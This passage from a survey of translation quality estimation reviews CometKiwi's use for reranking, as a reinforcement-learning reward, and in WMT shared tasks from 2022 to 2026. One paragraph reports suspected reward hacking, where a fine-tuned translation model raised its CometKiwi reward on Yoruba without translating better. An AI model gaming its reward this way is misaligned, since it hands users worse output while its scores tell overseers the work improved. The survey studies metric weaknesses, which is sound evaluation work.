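CometKiwi can also choose among candidate translations. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, had language models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. They used a single CometKiwi model of about half a billion parameters, so the official results of the six-model ensemble don't directly apply. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 sentences per model. The average rating of a small model rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4 with 1,024, close to the 69.4 that a much larger model received with one candidate.

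The same method failed on English–Icelandic. For one sentence about prison oversight, the output with a single candidate was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30. With 1,024 candidates, the winner scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. It would have passed EuroLLM's threshold despite being useless to an Icelandic reader. The Chinese text conveyed much of the sentence's meaning, which CometKiwi apparently rewarded while giving too little weight to the language.

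Choosing between translations is also hard when they are all good. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that, among the translations from the 2025 WMT competition that people had rated best for each paragraph, CometKiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.071 with the human ratings. MetricX, a metric from Google, reached 0.495 on the same translations.

CometKiwi's score can serve as the reward when training a translation system. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, averaged it with a measure of similarity in meaning between source and translation. Their system generated several translations of each sentence and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average. The smaller of their two models improved on all 13 target languages, as measured by overlap with human references, which was not part of the reward. CometKiwi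 was again weak on Yoruba, where it ranked translations of known relative quality less accurately than the similarity measure did. The larger model's Yoruba output improved by only 0.12 points on the overlap measure and got slightly worse on a version of COMET that uses references. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a system learns to raise the reward without doing the task better.

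### Metric interference

Each of these uses makes CometKiwi a poor measure of the result's quality. Its scores contain some error, so picking the highest-scoring translation favours those it scores too highly. If all the candidates for a sentence are equally good and the scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates will score about 0.18 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 about 0.32 too high.

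Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference, which they define as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Related metrics often have similar designs and training data, and so make similar mistakes. Switching from CometKiwi to COMET for the evaluation may therefore remove only part of the bias. Three of the paper's four authors, Guerreiro, Rei and Martins, also worked on CometKiwi, with Guerreiro and Rei as joint first authors.

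In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model to translate on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They picked the pairs at random or took those that one of three QE metrics scored highest, and then scored the resulting English–Chinese translations with all three metrics. For MetricX, lower is better:

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score |
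|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On every metric, the best-scoring model was the one whose training data had been filtered with that same metric. Filtering probably did help, since every filtered model scored better than the one trained on randomly selected data on all three metrics. But the table doesn't show which filter is best, because the answer depends on which metric is used to evaluate the models.

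Comparing metric rankings with human ratings shows the same bias. In the 2024 WMT translation competition, a version of Unbabel's Tower system used COMET to choose its final translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all eleven language pairs, but human judges did not.

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust as a remedy. It learns to predict the compromised metric's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations from systems that never used it. The predicted score replaces the real one for the system under test. The method needs no new human ratings, but the gain is small. Its agreement with human rankings was 0.685 on pairs of strong systems that included Tower, against 0.678 for plain COMET. The two were equal at 0.828 over all pairs that included Tower. The correction can only be partial because the other metrics share some of COMET's bias.

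The organisers of the 2025 competition based the official result on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned entrants that the automatic ranking might favour systems that had used QE to choose among their own translations.

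## What the shared tasks of 2022 and after showed about catching bad translations

The 2022 competition, where CometKiwi won the multilingual tasks, also tested whether QE systems could find critical errors, meaning errors that change the meaning in a misleading way. Few teams tried this task, and of the 991 submissions from the eleven teams in the competition, 810 were for sentence scores or word tags, 161 for explanations of scores, and only 20 for critical errors.

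The organisers also changed the data. Earlier rounds had relied mainly on DA scores and editors' corrections. In the 2022 report, Zerva and colleagues say these labels can obscure where an error is and how much it matters, so they added MQM labels for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. They supplied 26,000 training sentences for English–Marathi, almost three times as many as for any other pair with DA scores. Some came from the health pages of Britain's National Health Service, which resemble the hospital leaflet in the tablet example. English–Yoruba, the surprise pair, had only a test set.

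### Sentence scores and word tags

The four strongest teams (IST-Unbabel, Papago, NJUNLP and Alibaba) trained models on several languages and tasks at once, brought in outside data, and combined multiple models in their final entries. Because they combined these methods, the results can't show which one mattered most. Alibaba, however, trained a separate model for English–Marathi and tied for first place. BJTU-Toshiba tied for first on English–German MQM scores with an ensemble that included models trained only on German text.

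The extra Marathi data brought no obvious advantage. The best correlation on English–Marathi was 0.604, while on Pashto–English, which had no training set, it was 0.722. Zerva and colleagues noticed that correlations were higher on pairs with a more even mix of good and bad translations, such as Pashto–English and Khmer–English. That makes sense, since translations are easier to rank when their quality differs a lot. An operator with a good translation system should therefore expect lower correlations, because most of the system's output will be of similar quality.

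MQM scores were harder to predict than DA scores. The best average correlation was 0.474 for MQM, against 0.605 for DA with Yoruba excluded. Most MQM scores were near perfect, with a few very low ones, and systems often gave lower scores to sentences in which the expert had found no errors. Zerva and colleagues also mention small differences between the annotation guidelines for the training and test data.

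Some of the gap may come from the measure itself. Suppose 80% of the sentences have a perfect human score. A system that ranks the flawed sentences in exactly the right order, all below the perfect ones, would be ideal for catching bad translations. But if it gives the perfect sentences slightly different scores, its Spearman correlation is only about 0.70.

Papago's scores for Khmer–English ranked the translations well but were on the wrong scale. Their correlation was 0.653, compared with 0.579 for the baseline, yet their average error was 2.29 standard deviations, compared with the baseline's 0.62.

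Word-level errors remained hard to find. The best MCC on each language pair ranged from 0.258 for English–Japanese to 0.436 for English–Czech, all below the 0.56 of the hypothetical tagger that missed 40 of 100 bad words. Every team in this task seems to have trained on sentence scores and word tags together, so we can't tell from the results whether that helped.

### When an explanation points to the wrong words

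The organisers also tested whether LIME, an off-the-shelf method, could explain a low score. LIME makes many small changes to an input, typically by deleting words, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results and uses each word's weight in the formula as a measure of its importance. The organisers applied LIME to an OpenKiwi model they had trained only on sentence scores, and checked whether the most important words were the ones annotators had marked as wrong.

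On the three MQM pairs, LIME did no better than chance. On English–German, it found 7.4% of the marked words, while a random ranking found 12.4%. It beat the random ranking by a statistically significant margin on only two of the nine pairs, English–Czech and English–Japanese.

The model's sentence scores on English–German had a correlation of 0.414 with the human scores, so they distinguished bad translations from good ones to some extent, but LIME's explanations would have sent an editor to the wrong words. One possible reason is that deleting a wrong word leaves a gap, which is another error, so the score may not rise. CometKiwi's method, which uses attention and gradients instead of deletions, did much better on the same language pairs.

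### Planted critical errors

For the critical-error task, the organisers took translated news articles and used a tool called SMAUG to damage some of the translations. People then checked the damage in the test set. There were five kinds of error:

- added content that the source doesn't support
- missing content
- a wrong name
- a negation added or removed
- a wrong number, date or unit

The test covered English–German and Portuguese–English, with 500 sentences each. SMAUG could add or remove negations only in English, so the English–German test contained no negation errors and couldn't show whether a system would catch the missing "nicht" in the tablet sentence.

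Teams could enter in two settings. In the unconstrained setting, they could train on tens of thousands of examples that included SMAUG's errors. In the constrained setting, they could train only on ordinary quality labels, such as DA scores. Teams didn't have to choose a cut-off, because if the test set contained K errors, the organisers treated the K sentences with the worst scores as flagged.

This rule makes it easy to turn MCC into a catch rate. When a system flags as many sentences as there are errors, every miss is matched by one false alarm. The formula for MCC then simplifies, and the share of errors caught, called recall, is

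recall = MCC × (1 − p) + p,

where p is the share of sentences that contain an error. The report puts p at about 5%. CometKiwi's MCC was 0.564 on English–German and 0.721 on Portuguese–English, which would mean that it caught about 59% and 74% of the errors.

The official recall figures in the report's appendix are slightly higher, at 61.9% and 76.1%. They fit the MCC scores only if p was about 12.6% and 14.2%, or 63 and 71 errors in 500 sentences. The 5% may describe the whole dataset, but it can't be right for the test sets. These counts also fit the results of the other systems:

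| System | Trained on planted errors | English–German: caught (MCC) | Portuguese–English: caught (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | No | 39 of 63 (0.564) | 54 of 71 (0.721) |
| COMET-QE (baseline) | No | 12 of 63 (0.074) | 10 of 71 (−0.001) |
| KU X Upstage | Yes | 61 of 63 (0.964) | 70 of 71 (0.984) |
| XLM-RoBERTa (baseline) | Yes | 55 of 63 (0.855) | 67 of 71 (0.934) |
| aiXplain | Yes | 20 of 63 (0.219) | 21 of 71 (0.179) |

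CometKiwi was the only entry in the constrained setting. The team used a single model built on InfoXLM and trained on DA scores, rather than the six-model ensemble. It missed 24 errors in the English–German test and 17 in the Portuguese–English test. Because the tests contained so few errors, the share it caught is uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 50% to 73% for English–German and about 65% to 84% for Portuguese–English. The report doesn't break the misses down by type, so an operator can't tell whether CometKiwi is weaker on, for example, numbers than on names.

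The COMET-QE result is more worrying because the model had been among the best reference-free systems in the 2021 metrics competition, yet it detected critical errors only about as well as random guessing. A system can therefore agree well with human scores in general and still miss the errors that matter most.

Training on planted errors almost solved the task, but Zerva and colleagues don't conclude that critical errors are a solved problem. SMAUG's errors follow a fixed set of patterns, which a model can learn from enough examples. The team considers the constrained setting much more realistic, because real critical errors are rare and few datasets have labels for them. The aiXplain system did badly despite its training, probably because its inputs (a COMET-QE score and counts of linguistic features) contained too little information about critical errors.

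Even the constrained setting was probably easier than real use. The undamaged sentences were existing translations of published news articles, so most were presumably good, and few were likely to score as low as a damaged sentence. Raw machine output contains many clumsy translations, and a fluent sentence with one wrong number could easily score higher than those.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing K

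In practice, an operator doesn't know how many errors a batch contains and must choose a cut-off some other way. Suppose an operator had believed the 5% figure and flagged the worst 25 of the 500 German sentences. Even a perfect system would then have caught only 25 of the 63 errors, or 40%.

False alarms are the other problem, and they matter more when errors are rare. At the cut-off used in the test, CometKiwi flagged 24 of the 437 sound German sentences, or about 5.5%. If the same rates held for 100,000 sentences, 100 of them with critical errors, CometKiwi would catch about 62 of the 100 but also flag about 5,500 other sentences, so only about one flagged sentence in 90 would contain a critical error. That many false alarms might be acceptable for medical leaflets, and checking the flagged sentences would still be far less work than reading everything, but about 38 sentences with critical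 errors would reach readers.

In the 2022 report, Zerva and colleagues proposed that future competitions give every QE system a robustness score for critical errors as well as a correlation score. That would stop a system like COMET-QE from looking reliable on correlation alone.

### The 2024 competition

By 2024 the organisers were using a single public CometKiwi model from 2022, without further training, as the baseline. *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline was still among the joint best on all three MQM pairs, with correlations of 0.514 on English–German, 0.340 on English–Spanish and 0.441 on English–Hindi. Unbabel's newer ensemble, which used larger encoders, did significantly worse on English–Hindi. But on DA scores for four Indian languages, the best entries clearly beat the baseline. On English–Gujarati,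 for example, the top entry scored 0.757 and the baseline scored 0.661.

The 2024 report concluded that large language models still trailed on sentence scores, partly because they tended to give many translations the same few values. But the highest correlation on English–Hindi DA scores, 0.739, came from a team that combined repeated ratings from GPT-4o mini.

The organisers also built challenge sets for English–German and English–Spanish. Each item paired two translations of the same source to test which one a system would score higher. Unbabel's CometKiwi-based entry and a Llama 3.1 system from Pister Labs always scored a correct translation above one that drifted off topic or left out a substantial part of the text.

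This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one in 2022 because the omissions were large and the system only had to rank the bad translation below a good one. An operator usually has just one translation, and a bad translation can score lower than a good one and still be above the cut-off for release.

CometKiwi did worse on idioms. It often scored a word-for-word rendering above one that conveyed the meaning, even when the literal version made little sense. It also tended to give higher scores to translations that kept the source's word order. Zerva and colleagues suggest that this word-order bias may come from training data full of translations that follow the source closely. An operator relying on the scores could therefore send good idiomatic translations to an editor and release literal ones that make little sense.

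In the 2024 task on marking errors, critical errors were so rare that the organisers merged them with major ones. The official results do not measure performance on critical errors separately.

### Organisers who also compete

In 2022, Zerva and four of her co-organisers were also on the CometKiwi team, the only team in the constrained setting. Those four had helped build SMAUG, the tool used to plant the critical errors. The team entered a model it had trained for ordinary sentence scores, so it had little room to exploit knowledge of SMAUG.

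The 2024 report states that organisers from Unbabel and Instituto de Telecomunicações competed "without using prior access to test sets or any insider information". This assurance makes the conflict of interest public but doesn't describe any safeguards. The 2022 report has no statement about whether organisers had access to the test data.

### Where things stand after 2025 and 2026

In 2025 WMT merged the QE competition with the metrics competition, and Zerva co-authored the report, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The report found that large language models were best at judging which translation system was better overall. To the organisers' surprise, simple metrics that measure similarity to a reference translation did best on individual passages, but an operator without a reference cannot use them.

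Results on the 2025 challenge sets were also less encouraging than those of 2024. Lavie and colleagues report that current systems could give high scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. The perfect result of 2024 came from only two systems on two language pairs, so it was not strong evidence about QE in general.

WMT (2026) lists Zerva on the organising committee for the 2026 edition, and she is also a co-author of its findings paper. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a paper on Tencent's translation models, reproduce some of the official scores, averaged over eight language pairs. The passage score is a correlation based on differences between translations, and the system score measures agreement with people about which translation systems are better:

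| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Passage score | System score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best language models now lead on individual passages as well as on whole systems, without using references, so the conclusion of 2024 no longer holds. Size and general ability aren't enough on their own, since the older Llama model scored below chrF, which only counts overlapping strings of characters. CometKiwi came last of these six. The test was difficult for it because the passages were several sentences long and the languages included new additions such as Northern Sámi, but an operator choosing a QE system today would have better options.

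The 2026 edition also added a task close to an operator's actual decision. Systems had to predict, without a reference, whether each translation was free of errors and could go out without further human work. WMT (2026) counts a translation as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Unlike in the 2022 critical-error task, teams had to answer yes or no for each translation and so choose their own cut-offs. The organisers warned them not to apply the threshold of 85 to scores from other sources without checking it first.

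Garland and Berger (2026) designed their entry around this problem. In *Pterodactyl*, they compare two example systems that separate good translations from bad ones about equally well. One has a slightly higher peak MCC, but its MCC falls faster as the cut-off moves away from the best value. Because the 2026 annotation method was new, they couldn't know the best cut-off in advance, so they looked for a system whose MCC stayed fairly stable over a range of cut-offs. They point out that a company can avoid this guesswork by adapting the system to its own languages and kinds of text. The company would still need people to judge a sample of those translations, and a sample large enough to include critical errors could be expensive if such errors are rare.
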